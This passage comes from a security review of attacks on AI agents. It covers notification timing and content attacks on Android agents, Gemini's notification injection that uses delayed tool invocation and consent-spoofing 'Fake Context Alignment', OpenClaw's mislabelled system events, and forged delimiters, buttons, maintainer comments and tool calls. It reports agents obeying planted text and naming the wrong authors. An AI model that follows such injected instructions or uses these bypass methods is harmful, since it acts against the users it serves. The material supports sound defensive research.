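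The share of tasks completed is easier to interpret. The table shows this share for GPT-4o with three AndroidWorld agents that give the model different inputs. The text list in the table is Android's accessibility tree, which describes the elements on the screen. The last column shows the share of tasks in which the agent tapped the notification by mistake during the timing attack.

| What the model receives | No attack | Content attack | Timing attack | Both | Tapped the notification |
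|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 54% | 34% | 31% | 29% | 26% |
| Screenshots and text list | 61% | 39% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| Text list | 53% | 43% | 33% | 28% | 26% |

The highest rate of mistaken taps for any model was 26%. With GPT-4o, the timing attack reduced the share of completed tasks by 20 to 27 percentage points. This drop is roughly the same as the rate of mistaken taps, so most of these taps probably made the agent fail its task. In AppAgent, the rate of mistaken taps was lower, at 9% to 11%.

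Task completion is also a flawed measure, because some tasks asked the agent to turn on a setting, such as Wi-Fi, that was already on. An agent passed these tasks if it believed the false message and stopped immediately. Without them, GLM-4V-Plus's completion rate under the combined attack was 2% instead of 11%. A few weak models scored higher under attack than without it, partly because the false message made them stop when they would otherwise have repeated the same steps.

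The researchers also tried other notification texts on GLM-4V-Plus. When a notification told the agent to open YouTube in the middle of an audio recording task, the model attributed the request to the user in its reasoning. This is instruction injection with a false source, although the notification did not claim to come from the user. More complicated texts tended to fail.

The researchers gave the attacker a large advantage by launching each timing attack at the moment the model began reasoning, which someone who knows only the phone number could not do. However, an agent that waits several seconds for every decision spends much of its time waiting, so even a randomly timed message would often arrive before it acts. The sender would have more trouble hitting a step where the notification covers the next button.

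### Defences in the 2025 study

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested one defence, a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to ignore notification content unrelated to its goal. With GPT-4o, completion under the content attack rose from 39% to 40% when the agent received both screenshots and text, but fell from 34% to 31% when it received only screenshots. Across the models, adding the sentence raised the attack's success rate more often than it lowered it. Some of these changes may be noise, since that rate depends on counting steps, but the results give little reason to rely on this defence. It also can't prevent a mistimed tap, because the model has chosen its action before the notification appears.

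They discussed three other defences without testing them. Turning on Do Not Disturb would keep notifications off the screen, but some tasks need them, and an attacker could use another interruption such as a phone call. A second agent could inspect the input for attacks. Longer step-by-step reasoning might help the model notice a false message, but it would lengthen the reasoning gap. Qian and colleagues make the same objection to safety measures that force an agent to pause and think before acting.

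### Tests of newer models

*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, October 2025) tested more capable models. In 75 of its 110 cases, a pop-up window or a deceptive text message notification interrupted the task. A small program on the emulated phone displayed the interruption when the agent took a particular action, such as opening an app. The main measure was the share of cases in which the attack fully or partly succeeded, excluding those in which the agent failed without being deceived.

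That share was 16.4% for GPT-5 and between 40% and 56% for the other models. GPT-5 also completed more tasks than any other model, so a more capable agent is not necessarily easier to mislead. The overall figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 notification results, because they include 24 cases in which the user's own request was harmful and the main results don't separate notifications from pop-ups.

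Extra thinking had mixed effects in these tests. When the agent reviewed its own actions, the rate for GPT-4o fell from 55% to 49%. Turning on a reasoning mode left Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at 40% and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 55% to 60%.

Two tests from 2026 use newer models or a more thorough method but don't cover notifications. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, with instructions planted in messages, emails, web pages, stored files and tool results. The attacks succeeded in 40.4% to 66.9% of the cases in which the agent reached the planted text. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at 47.5%. Attacks through emails and text messages worked well against all the general-purpose models. This is indirect evidence about notifications, since a text message can appear in a notification before the agent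 opens it in the app.

A safety prompt helped more in this study than in the 2025 one, lowering the attack rate from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the agents often resisted the attack by giving up on the task. For Qwen3.5, the number of runs that ended this way rose from 2 to 20, while the number in which it resisted the attack and completed the task rose only from 58 to 60.

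*MobileProbe* excludes notifications because they disappear quickly and have too little space for complex instructions. An agent that takes a screenshot every ten seconds could miss one. This is a reasonable objection to the content attack, but a notification can catch a mistimed tap without containing any instructions. Because notifications can reach the agent in any app, they also avoid a problem that *MobileProbe* identifies in other tests, where researchers plant text on one page and count an agent as safe if it never opens that page.

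None of these studies gives a separate rate at which a 2026 model believes or obeys a notification.

### The reasoning gap in 2026

The timing attack has better recent evidence. Qian and colleagues tested six open-source Android agents, most of them running on the model Qwen3-VL-Plus, and measured average gaps of between 4.2 and 15.4 seconds. Their attacker needs more access than someone who sends a text message, because the user must have installed the attacker's app and asked the agent to use it. The app needs none of Android's sensitive permissions.

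In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to write something in a notes app that the attacker controls. The agent takes a screenshot and decides to tap the new-note button. Before it taps, the notes app opens a shopping app whose purchase button is in the same position, so the tap buys the product. The paper's term for this attack is action rebinding. The single-tap version worked every time, and each agent carried out at least 10 of 15 harmful tasks, which included sending a text message and installing an app.

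The longer attacks use notifications to return the agent to the attacker's app between steps. After a misdirected tap, the agent sees the wrong app and tries to go back. The attacker's app then places a notification over the back button, so the agent taps the notification instead and returns to the attacker's app. An agent with permission to use only certain apps was easier to lead through these attacks because it quickly returned to the attacker's app whenever it ended up in another one.

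Confirmation dialogs almost always stopped these attacks unless the attacker first prepared the agent. Agents refused in 59 of 60 trials when a dialog asked to delete files without any earlier explanation, but they approved the deletion in 34 of 60 when the attacker's app had first displayed a false message about a full cache. The forged message made the dialog look like part of the user's task.

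Similar gaps exist on desktop computers, but a small notification is less useful to an attacker there. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds for an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 over ten tasks. The tests assumed an attacker who could already run programs on the user's computer. A banner in the corner of the screen redirected none of 45 clicks because it was too far from the buttons the agent was trying to click. A full-screen window redirected 30 of 45, and a hidden window that appeared exactly over the right button redirected all 45.

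A notification is more likely to cover the button an agent needs if the agent is using a phone rather than a laptop. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that notifications take up 13.4% of a phone's screen on average, compared with 1.2% of a laptop's. A harness could catch many mistimed taps by comparing the screen with the earlier screenshot just before each tap, as Xu proposes.

### Gemini and the delayed command

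*Gemini’s Secret Affair* (3 June 2026), by Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, describes attacks on Gemini's voice assistant for Android. The user asks Gemini to read out new notifications, often while driving or otherwise unable to look at the phone. Gemini's tool fetches the notifications and adds their text to the context. One is a message from the attacker containing instructions, which Gemini follows.

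At first these instructions could change only what Gemini told the user. For example, Gemini could report an invented message from the user's manager asking for documents in a particular online folder. The attacker didn't need to know the manager's name, because they could instruct Gemini to attribute the false message to the first real sender among the notifications. The user would then receive the forged signal from an assistant they normally trust.

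Making Gemini use another tool was harder because Google had already blocked instructions in outside content from immediately starting an unrelated tool. The researcher Johann Rehberger had published a way around this kind of restriction, called delayed tool invocation. The attacker plants text instructing the model to wait and use the tool after the user's next reply, such as "thanks". The tool call then follows the user's reply, even though the user never asked for the call.

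SafeBreach's earlier project, *Invitation Is All You Need*, used this method with instructions planted in calendar invitations. Google responded by adding another defence. When Yair tried a delayed command through a notification, Gemini refused every time.

### What the user hears and what the check reads

Yair then looked for cases in which Gemini would still use the tool. It opened a smart window if the user explicitly asked, or if the planted text made Gemini ask whether to open the window and the user answered "yes". From testing the product from outside, Yair inferred that a security check was probably comparing the user's latest reply with Gemini's latest output to see whether the "yes" made sense as permission.

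The attacker therefore needed Gemini to ask for permission without the user understanding the question. Yair calls this Fake Context Alignment. It works well on voice assistants because Gemini turns on the microphone whenever it asks a question, and the user usually gives a short answer.

| Version | What the user hears | What the check presumably reads |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | A sentence in Chinese, then an English question about whether that was all | A Chinese request to open the window, the English question, and "yes" |
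| Muted link | An apology for an error and a question about whether the user is still there | The same words, a link whose text asks to open the window, and "yes" |
| Combined | An ordinary English question | The English question, a link containing the Chinese request, and "yes" |

In the foreign-language version, a user who doesn't know Chinese is likely to mistake the Chinese sentence for a glitch and answer the English question. The muted version relied on Gemini's speech output, which didn't read out links covered by clickable text. The request was visible on the screen, but a driver wouldn't have looked. Combining the two versions made the request hard to understand even for someone who looked at the screen.

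In each version, the user's "yes" is genuine and the request is in the conversation, but the check matches the "yes" to a different question from the one the user answered.

### Demonstrated actions and Google's response

SafeBreach published demonstrations of several results. Besides inventing messages from contacts, the attacks made Gemini:

- open a connected window in the user's home
- start Zoom, join a meeting and stream the user's video
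- save a false name for the user in its long-term memory
- schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm

The Zoom attack also had to get past a defence in Gemini, which wouldn't open web addresses unless Google's Safe Browsing database listed them as safe. Yair found that a harmless website eventually gets that status, and that Gemini would then follow a redirect from the site to a Zoom meeting without asking the user. For the demonstration, he set the test phone to connect to a local server instead of SafeBreach's own website, which never contained such a redirect.

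The last two actions, changing Gemini's memory and scheduling recurring tasks, had failed when the calendar project tried them with delayed tool invocation. Their effects would also outlast the conversation. SafeBreach warns that a false memory could affect the user's other devices, because Gemini stores its memory with the account, not on the phone.

SafeBreach reported the flaws to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, which screens text for attacks, had mitigated the problem. Google made the change on its servers, so users didn't need to install anything. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. It also noted that users can stop Gemini from reading notifications by disconnecting its Utilities app or withdrawing a permission in Android's settings.

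SafeBreach gives no success rates for Fake Context Alignment, so its demonstrations show that the attacks were possible but not how reliable they were. It mentions only the classifier when describing the fix, so it is unclear whether Google also changed how it matches a "yes" to a question. If Google didn't, the protection depends on recognising the planted text, which the filters in Shah's tests of log entries usually failed to do.

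### A changed screen and a misunderstood question

In a mistimed tap, the agent is wrong about what is on its screen because the screen changed after it took the screenshot. The message that causes the error can be authentic, harmless and true, so checking its sender or content wouldn't prevent the error. Looking at the screen again before tapping might.

Fake Context Alignment deceives the system about the user's consent by getting the user to say "yes" to an action they don't know about. Checking the screen again wouldn't expose the attack, because the request really is there, and neither would recognising the user's voice, because the right person did say "yes". To prevent this, the system would have to make sure that the user understood which action they were approving. A code for each request, as in Claude Code's relayed permission prompts, would partly help, because a user who had never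 heard the code could not approve the request by accident.

Fake Context Alignment works only if Gemini first obeys instructions in a notification, so a model that reliably ignored them would prevent the attack. A mistimed tap, however, requires no mistake by the model. A better model would prevent it only by being much faster or by choosing actions that don't depend on the screen staying the same.

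## OpenClaw and outside events labelled as system messages

If an agent's harness presents outside text as a system message, an attacker doesn't need to imitate one convincingly. OpenClaw had several faults of this kind in early 2026. It is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, and it can run commands, edit files and use a browser.

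Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) report in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on 29 January 2026. Within weeks it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. A central process called the gateway authenticates incoming connections and passes messages to the agent.

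### How an event reaches the model

A personal agent is more useful if it can react to a new email or a finished job while its owner is away. OpenClaw uses system events for this, and OpenClaw's *System*, a page of the project's documentation, describes how they travel:

1. The gateway receives a piece of text. The owner may have typed it as a command, another service may have sent it to a webhook, or OpenClaw's own code may be reporting that a background command or scheduled task has finished.
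2. The gateway queues the text as an event for one of the agent's conversations, normally the main one.
3. At regular intervals OpenClaw wakes the agent to check for anything that needs attention. This is called a heartbeat, and the sender of an event can also request one immediately.
4. At the heartbeat, OpenClaw inserts the event into the prompt as a line starting with "System:". The model reads this line along with the rest of the context.

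By the fourth step, the request that brought the text in has ended, so the model depends on the harness to have kept track of where the text came from. OpenClaw did this by marking each event as trusted or untrusted.

The webhook for waking the agent is `/hooks/wake`. According to a copy of OpenClaw's webhook documentation in the openskynet project, every request must include a secret token and text describing the event, such as "New email received".

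### Five advisories

A security advisory describes a software flaw and names the version that fixes it. It is evidence that the flaw existed, not that anyone used it in an attack. Three of the flaws below have a CVE number, an identifier from the common catalogue of software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose assessments appear in public records such as GCVE's *CVE-2026-43534* (2026), recorded no exploitation of these three.

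The earliest of the five advisories, GitHub's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026), appeared on 17 February. OpenClaw could add a Slack channel's topic and description to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, where they were treated as trusted input. Anyone able to edit a channel's topic could therefore insert text among the agent's most authoritative instructions. The flaw, CVE-2026-24764, affected users who had connected Slack to a version before 2026.2.3, which fixed it. The other four flaws were in the event channel, not the system prompt.

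On 9 April, GitHub's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) reported that text sent to the wake hook, or in requests that a user's settings convert into wake events, entered the prompt as a trusted "System:" line. OpenClaw should have treated it as an untrusted event. The advisory lists versions up to 2026.4.2 as affected and 2026.4.8 as fixed. The trusted label may have been part of the original design, since the sample request in the webhook documentation has "System line" as its text.

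GitHub's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) came out on the same day and covers the same versions. An agent can run a long command in the background. When the command finished, OpenClaw in these versions could put its output into a trusted event, even though the output may contain text from a web page or file that the command had read. The developers had intended to downgrade these events, but the code for commands running on the local machine didn't do so. Version 2026.4.8 also fixed this.

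The fourth flaw, CVE-2026-43534, involved a much shorter piece of text, the name given for a webhook. An outside service can start an agent run through a webhook, and OpenClaw copied the hook's name into a trusted event. GitHub's *GHSA-7G8C-CFR3-VQQR* (2026) explains that versions before 2026.4.10 neither cleaned this name nor marked the event as untrusted, and that the fix does both. A developer checking where an attacker might plant a message could easily overlook a name, just as Straiker's username field looked like an unlikely place for a health alert.

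GitHub's *GHSA-57R2-H2WJ-G887* (2026), published on 25 April, concerns scheduled tasks triggered by a webhook. OpenClaw runs such a task in a separate conversation and passes the output to the main one, so that the agent there knows what happened. In versions before 2026.4.20, the output could arrive without its untrusted label. The fix makes the delivery code pass the label on. The flaw, CVE-2026-44999, resembles the case of Sentry's agent Seer because in both, text from a trusted component could repeat what a stranger had written.

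The last advisory also shows a weakness in OpenClaw's design, which trusted any event without an explicit untrusted flag. If a developer forgot the flag, OpenClaw treated outside text as trusted. With the opposite default, the same mistake would only have caused the agent to treat a genuine system message as untrusted.

### Labels and permissions

Correcting the labels didn't limit what the agent could do in response to an event. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-43566* (2026) describes a related flaw in versions from 2026.4.7 up to, but not including, 2026.4.14. OpenClaw should have reduced a run's permissions when an untrusted wake event started it, but the run could keep permissions close to the owner's. The affected versions include 2026.4.8, which corrected the label on wake events, so an agent running that version would have received the event as untrusted text but could still act on it with nearly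 the owner's permissions.

OpenClaw has since changed how it delivers events. In a later edition of its *System*, an event sent for immediate delivery goes to "ordinary session execution" and waits behind existing work. This edition no longer mentions a "System:" line.

### An authenticated caller without system authority

The wake hook required a token, so a stranger who found only its address couldn't use it. The labelling flaw would remain even if this check worked perfectly.

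If the owner had connected a mail service to the hook, and the service reported each new email with its subject line, OpenClaw would have presented the service's text and a subject line written by a stranger together as one system message.

The system label would have been wrong even if the mail service had written the whole message, because the service's token authorized it to wake the agent and report new mail, not to send system messages. A cryptographic signature on the request wouldn't have changed that.

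OpenClaw could have given the service the authority it needed by letting it wake the agent and labelling its text as an outside report. The agent would still have learned about the email, and the owner's instructions would have determined what it did next.

### Ratings from low to critical

The five flaws are similar but have different severity ratings. Most of the ratings rely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts answers to a fixed list of questions into a score from 0 to 10. The questions cover what an attacker needs, such as an account or network access, and how badly the attack would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

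GitHub publishes the project's advisories in a reviewed database. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software flaws, separately scored two of the five in *CVE-2026-43534* (2026) and *CVE-2026-44999* (2026).

| Outside text | Rating in GitHub's database | Rating by VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Slack topic or description | Low (3.7) | |
| Wake-hook text | High (8.5) | |
| Background command output | High (7.3) | |
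| Hook name | Moderate | Critical (9.3) |
| Scheduled-task output | Low | Medium (6.3) |

The Slack score uses an older version of the scale, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. GitHub's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) mentions remote code execution in its title, which means an attacker could run programs on the user's machine, but the score is based on a difficult attack with limited damage. The wake-hook score is based on an easy attack with severe damage to all three properties. In both cases, however, the attacker only gets text into a trusted part of the prompt, and the model has to act on it before any harm follows.

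The hook-name flaw is rated moderate in GitHub's database, high with a score of 7.5 in GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026), and critical in VulnCheck's. VulnCheck assumed that someone with no privileges could attack over the network and cause a serious loss of both confidentiality and integrity. GitLab assumed the same access but only a loss of integrity. But OpenClaw requires a token with every hook request, so their assumption about privileges holds only if a service that has the token passes on the attacker's text.

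The scorers also disagreed about what harm the scheduled-task flaw could do. GitHub scored it as a small loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, while VulnCheck scored it the other way around. GitHub's choice is easier to understand, because a false label directly affects the information the agent acts on, while a leak would require a further step.

The maintainers said they gave the scheduled-task flaw a low rating because it is a labelling issue that can make prompt injection more effective but doesn't directly bypass the gateway's authentication, the rules on tools or the sandbox, which is the container that confines the agent. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* likewise states that an attack using prompt injection alone isn't a vulnerability unless it gets past one of these barriers. The project advises users to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage a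 manipulated agent can do.

The maintainers applied the same principle to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, which concerns a weak restriction on the gateway settings that an agent could change. They kept its rating at high because the restriction was an explicit boundary between the model and the operator. They don't treat the model as trusted, so a flaw that lets it change its operator's settings is serious even if an attacker has to mislead it first.

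This is a sensible way to rank flaws, but the published ratings don't follow it consistently. The wake-hook and background-output advisories describe no bypass of a tool rule or sandbox, yet both are rated high. OpenClaw's default settings also weaken the argument for a low rating, because an attacker who misleads the agent can get it to run commands on the host machine without having to bypass an approval step. A low rating is more reasonable for a confined agent with few tools.

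The critical rating has a different weakness. None of the five advisories measures how much the trusted label increases an attacker's chance of misleading the agent. That increase is the flaw's contribution, since an attacker could also try with an event marked as untrusted. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, phrasing mattered more than role tags inside a small model, which suggests that the increase could be modest. But OpenClaw works with many models, and some may give much more weight to a line marked "System:". Testing the same event text with and without the trusted label would help settle the question.

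### The place of these faults among OpenClaw's advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues first analysed 190 OpenClaw advisories in February 2026, then extended the study to the 470 filed between 31 January and 15 April. They sorted the advisories by the part of the system where the flaw occurred.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 |
| Messages and webhooks from chat platforms | 35 | 119 |
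| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool calls | 40 | 69 |
| Container that confines the agent | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Model's context | 5 | 11 |
| Other | 0 | 6 |

Flaws in the model's context made up 2.6% of the first set and 2.3% of the second. Most of OpenClaw's recorded problems were therefore more conventional, such as a command filter that parsed shell syntax incorrectly or a gateway that sent its access token to an attacker's server.

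The small share probably understates how often OpenClaw gave outside text the wrong status. The hook-name and scheduled-task advisories came out after the study's cut-off date. The categories follow the software's components, so a mislabelled webhook event could also count as a gateway or chat-platform flaw. The maintainers also don't treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, which would keep some reports out of the advisories.

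The Slack topic is one of four cases the study found in which OpenClaw put outside text into the context and its design didn't account for someone writing that text to look like an instruction. The others involved headers copied into logs and the names of linked resources and folders. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that developers can usually treat such text as mere information, but not in a system where everything in the context can influence what the program does next.

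They also go too far in arguing that prompt injection makes the rules on tools irrelevant because a misled model may ask for a tool that those rules would have denied. If the harness enforces a rule against a tool, a misled model can't use it. The rules don't protect against actions they already allow, which for a personal agent can include sending messages or deleting files.

One advisory in the study concerns text mislabelled as the user's words. OpenClaw lets an agent in one conversation send a message to an agent in another. The receiving conversation stored the message under the role "user", with nothing to distinguish it from something the user had typed. This was partly because model providers expect user and assistant messages to alternate. An attacker who misled one agent could therefore give instructions to others in the user's name.

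The developers kept the role and added a separate provenance record with three possible values: an outside user, another conversation or the system itself. When OpenClaw rebuilds the context, it adds a short note to any message from another conversation. Its memory feature skips these messages, so it doesn't later replay them as the owner's words. The gateway's code can rely on the provenance record, but the model still has to interpret the note correctly.

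In the February set, another 13 advisories concerned chat adapters that checked senders by names that users could change. For example, if an agent's owner on Nextcloud Talk had approved "alice", anyone could pass the check by taking that display name. This is an authentication failure. Checking permanent account numbers fixes it, but would not fix the wake hook, which accepted messages from the right service and then gave their text too much authority.

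Suwansathit and colleagues attribute many of OpenClaw's flaws to a single design problem, the lack of a shared rule for deciding which input to trust. Each part of the program instead applied its own rules at each point where it handled input. The event-channel flaws fit this description well. Different code created each kind of event, so fixing the wake hook didn't fix hook names, and fixing hook names didn't fix scheduled tasks.

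### Reminders inside Claude Code's tool results

Claude Code's harness also inserts its own messages into outside text. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy of the tool's instructions that a user published in early 2026, states that tool results and user messages may contain system-reminder tags. It instructs the model to treat text in these tags as information from the system, not directly related to the result or message around it.

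A harness might use a tag to mark a reminder that it adds after the contents of a file. The model then receives a single tool result containing both the file, which anyone could have written, and the harness's reminder. In OpenClaw's event channel, the harness put a trusted label on outside text. Claude Code labels its reminders correctly, but an attacker can type the same tag into a file or web page that the agent will read.

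The instructions also warn the model that tool results may include data from outside sources, and tell it to alert the user if it suspects prompt injection. But they provide no nonce (a random value that an attacker couldn't predict) or other way to tell a real reminder from an imitation. An irrelevant reminder isn't grounds for suspicion either, because the instructions tell the model to expect reminders unrelated to the surrounding text.

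The published instructions don't describe any filter for imitation tags. The harness could still remove or rewrite them before the model sees the text, since a programmer needn't mention that step in the prompt. If an imitation did reach the model intact, the model would have to decide from the wording and circumstances whether the harness had written it.

Claude Code's hooks raise a problem closer to OpenClaw's. Hooks are commands that a user sets to run automatically at certain points, such as after each file edit. Claude Code's instructions tell the model to treat feedback from hooks as coming from the user. That makes sense for a fixed message the user wrote, such as a reminder to run the tests. But a hook might run a code checker whose error message quotes a line from a downloaded file, and the instructions would then tell the model to treat a stranger's words as the user's.

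## Forged authors, buttons and tool results

OpenClaw's labelling faults were errors in ordinary code, and its developers could correct them. But a model can also misread a context that the harness has labelled correctly. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this in July 2026 with agent data injection attacks on commercial products. The attacks made browser agents click the wrong button, and made coding agents run a stranger's command and merge code they had never read.

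### Three kinds of text in the context

Choi and colleagues' theory divides the context into three parts:

- I, the instructions, which come from the user and the agent's developer.
- T, the trusted data, which are facts that outsiders shouldn't be able to set, such as an email's sender, a button's identifier or the record of which tools have run.
- U, the untrusted data, which is content that outsiders can write, such as an email's body.

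The attacker's text, A, always arrives as part of U. Let M stand for what the model does with a given context. Instruction injection succeeds when the model behaves as if A were in I:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection succeeds when the model behaves as if A were in T:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

In the second case, I stays the same, so the agent is still working on the user's task and has only the facts wrong. Training a model to separate instructions from data doesn't address this, because T and U are both data. They usually arrive in the same tool result under the same role label, often a few characters apart.

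### Why a model accepts a false delimiter

Suppose an agent's email tool returns messages in JSON, a format that puts each record in curly braces and its field names and text in quotation marks. Mallory sends the user an email with text partway through the body that is made to look like the end of that email and the start of another one from Alice.

| | What the mail program finds | What a deceived model finds |
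|---|---|---|
| Number of emails | One | Two |
| Body of Mallory's email | Everything she wrote | Only her opening words |
| Email from Alice | None | One, with text that Mallory wrote |

Programmers solved this problem for ordinary software long ago. When the tool converts Mallory's text to JSON, it escapes every quotation mark she typed by putting a backslash before it. A parser, the code that reads JSON, treats an escaped quotation mark as an ordinary character and ends the body only at the first one without a backslash, so it never finds a second email.

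A language model receives the record as tokens and infers from their overall pattern where one email ends and the next begins, rather than applying this rule. An escaped quotation mark still looks much like a real one, and the text after it has the field names and layout of an email. Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection. In the older, deterministic kind, the attacker has to get a specific character past a program, so removing or escaping that character stops the attack. The probabilistic kind works even when the tool has escaped everything correctly, and a developer who checked the tool's output with a parser would find nothing wrong.

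### A review that reuses a button's identifier

The code behind a web page is long, so browser agents usually give the model a condensed version. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a security analysis of Anthropic's browser agent, describes this version as a tree in which each button or text box has a unique identifier. The harness uses a table that the model never receives to link each identifier to the real element on the page.

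Choi and colleagues attacked this arrangement with a product review:

1. The attacker posts a review on a shop's page. Part of it has the layout of an entry for a "Read More" button, and the entry includes the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button.
2. A user asks the agent to summarise the reviews.
3. The harness numbers the elements of the page in order and sends the condensed version to the model. It lists the real buttons correctly and includes the review as text.
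4. The model takes the planted entry for a real button that would show more of the reviews, and asks the harness to click on that identifier.
5. The harness looks up the identifier in its table, finds "Buy Now" and clicks on it.

On the researchers' test site this was a one-click purchase button, so the agent placed an order. The attacker hadn't changed the page's buttons or the harness's table. The model's decision was reasonable given the information it had, since someone summarising reviews would want to read all of them.

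The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Nanobrowser (an open-source browser agent) and Antigravity (a Google coding agent that can also browse). Antigravity also gives the model each element's position on the screen. The researchers could forge these positions too, which let them choose where the agent clicked.

The attacker has to know the button's identifier in advance, which was possible because all three agents numbered elements in sequence. A purchase button near the top of a page would keep its number however many reviews came after it, though on a real shop's site a personalised banner above the button might change its number.

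ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack because it identifies each element by a nonce. The attacker writes the review before Atlas generates the nonce, so the planted entry can't include the correct value, and an incorrect value doesn't lead to the purchase button. Atlas's model may be no better at recognising a false button. In the researchers' separate model tests, most attacks succeeded again once the attacker had the correct nonce.

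### A comment that imitates a maintainer

The second demonstration used GitHub, where programmers publish code and discuss its faults in threads called issues. Anyone can comment on a public project's issues. The people in charge of the project are called maintainers, and GitHub marks their comments with their role.

A developer runs into an error that others have already reported. Because strangers may post harmful advice, the developer tells a coding agent to apply only the maintainer's suggested fix. The agent fetches the comments, each with its author's name and role. This precaution normally works, and the agents in the study generally refused to run a command suggested by an unknown user.

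The attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like the end of that comment and the start of another, in which a maintainer called Alice recommends installing a package. GitHub records the attacker as the author of the whole text, and the tool passes this on correctly. But the model treats the text as two comments and attributes the recommendation to Alice. It then requests permission to install the package. If the developer approves, the attacker's code runs on their computer.

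Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. They read issues through one of two tools made by GitHub, which return comments either as JSON or as plain text with line breaks and bold type between them, and the researchers could imitate both formats.

This attack works partly because of the developer's precaution. If an agent trusts only maintainers, an attacker has a reason to forge a maintainer's name, whereas an ordinary comment could easily mislead an agent that ignored authorship. The same is true of an agent that acts only on emails from the user's manager.

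The researchers also forged authors in places where the agent only reports what it has read. ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, named the wrong person as a message's sender. When Claude Code summarised a Slack channel, it attributed an ordinary workspace member's message to the channel's administrator. The agent takes no harmful action in these cases, but the false report may lead the user to take one.

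### A code review that never took place

On GitHub, a pull request is a proposal to change a project's code. An agent fetches the proposal's written description and its code changes with separate tool calls. In the third demonstration, the attacker forged one of these calls and its result.

1. The attacker submits a pull request that contains malicious code. Its description includes text that imitates the end of a tool result, then a new call to fetch the code changes, then a result showing a harmless change.
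2. The developer asks the agent to review the pull request and merge it if it looks good.
3. The agent fetches the description. This is the only part of the pull request it has read.
4. The model takes the planted text for a second, completed tool call and concludes that it already has the code changes.
5. It reviews the harmless change, finds nothing wrong and asks to merge the pull request.
6. The developer approves, and the malicious code becomes part of the project.

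In the researchers' example, the forged result showed a change that made a login page hide passwords as people typed them. The real change inserted a script that read the page's cookies, the small files a site uses for things like keeping someone logged in. The attack worked on the same three coding agents, although each marks tool calls differently. Claude Code and Gemini CLI use special markers, and Codex uses line breaks.

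Forging a complete tool call is the most flexible of the three attacks because the attacker can invent the result of any tool the agent has. The forged button and the forged maintainer each change one kind of fact. Choi and colleagues also mention false price comparisons in a shopping agent as a possibility. The forgery lasts only as long as the context, unlike a false entry in an agent's stored memory.

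Ordinary software can also accept a forged tool call as real. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes faults in the three companies' agent software that two security researchers presented in August 2026. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), a logged-in user could put a record formatted as a tool call in the last message of a request, and the harness would run the tool without calling the model. AWS fixed this by rejecting any such record from a caller.

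That fix was simple because the mistake was in the code. In the pull request attack, the harness runs one tool and records the call correctly, but the model misreads the result. A similar check on incoming requests would not prevent this.

### What the user saw before approving

Claude in Chrome asked for permission before clicking, and the coding agents asked before running commands. The user could therefore have stopped each of these attacks, but the permission prompts gave them little reason to.

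| Attack | What the approval prompt displayed | What the software had on record |
|---|---|---|
| False button | That Claude wanted to click on the site, with no button named | The identifier belonged to "Buy Now" |
| False maintainer | The install command, described as the maintainer's suggestion | The attacker wrote the comment |
| False code review | The merge command, described as merging the pull request | The agent had never fetched the code changes |

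The click prompt left out the one fact the user needed. The prompt for the install command was worse, because the deceived model had written the description. If a developer had wondered whether the command was safe, their own agent would have repeated the attacker's claim about the maintainer. For the merge, the agent's displayed reasoning looked normal because it described a review of harmless code.

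In all three cases, some part of the ordinary software held the correct information, but the prompt didn't use it. Claude in Chrome could have looked up the identifier in its table and asked the user for permission to click "Buy Now", which would probably have stopped the purchase. The other two cases are harder to fix this way. To warn the developer about the install command, the harness would have to detect that the decision depended on who wrote a particular comment, and only the model's reasoning shows that. For the merge, the harness would need a rule that a review requires fetching the code.

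A developer could also open the pull request on GitHub and read the changes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this would expose the attack but point out that it defeats the purpose of an automated review.

### Tests on six models

The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible. To measure how often they work, Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without a surrounding agent or any added defence. Each model received a tool result and a question about it, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model answered with the attacker's planted data.

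Of the benchmark's 157 test cases, 112 use JSON data, such as emails, calendar events, cloud files and GitHub comments, and 45 use condensed web pages. On unaltered data, the models answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions correctly and at least 97.8% of the web questions. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | JSON | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
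| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
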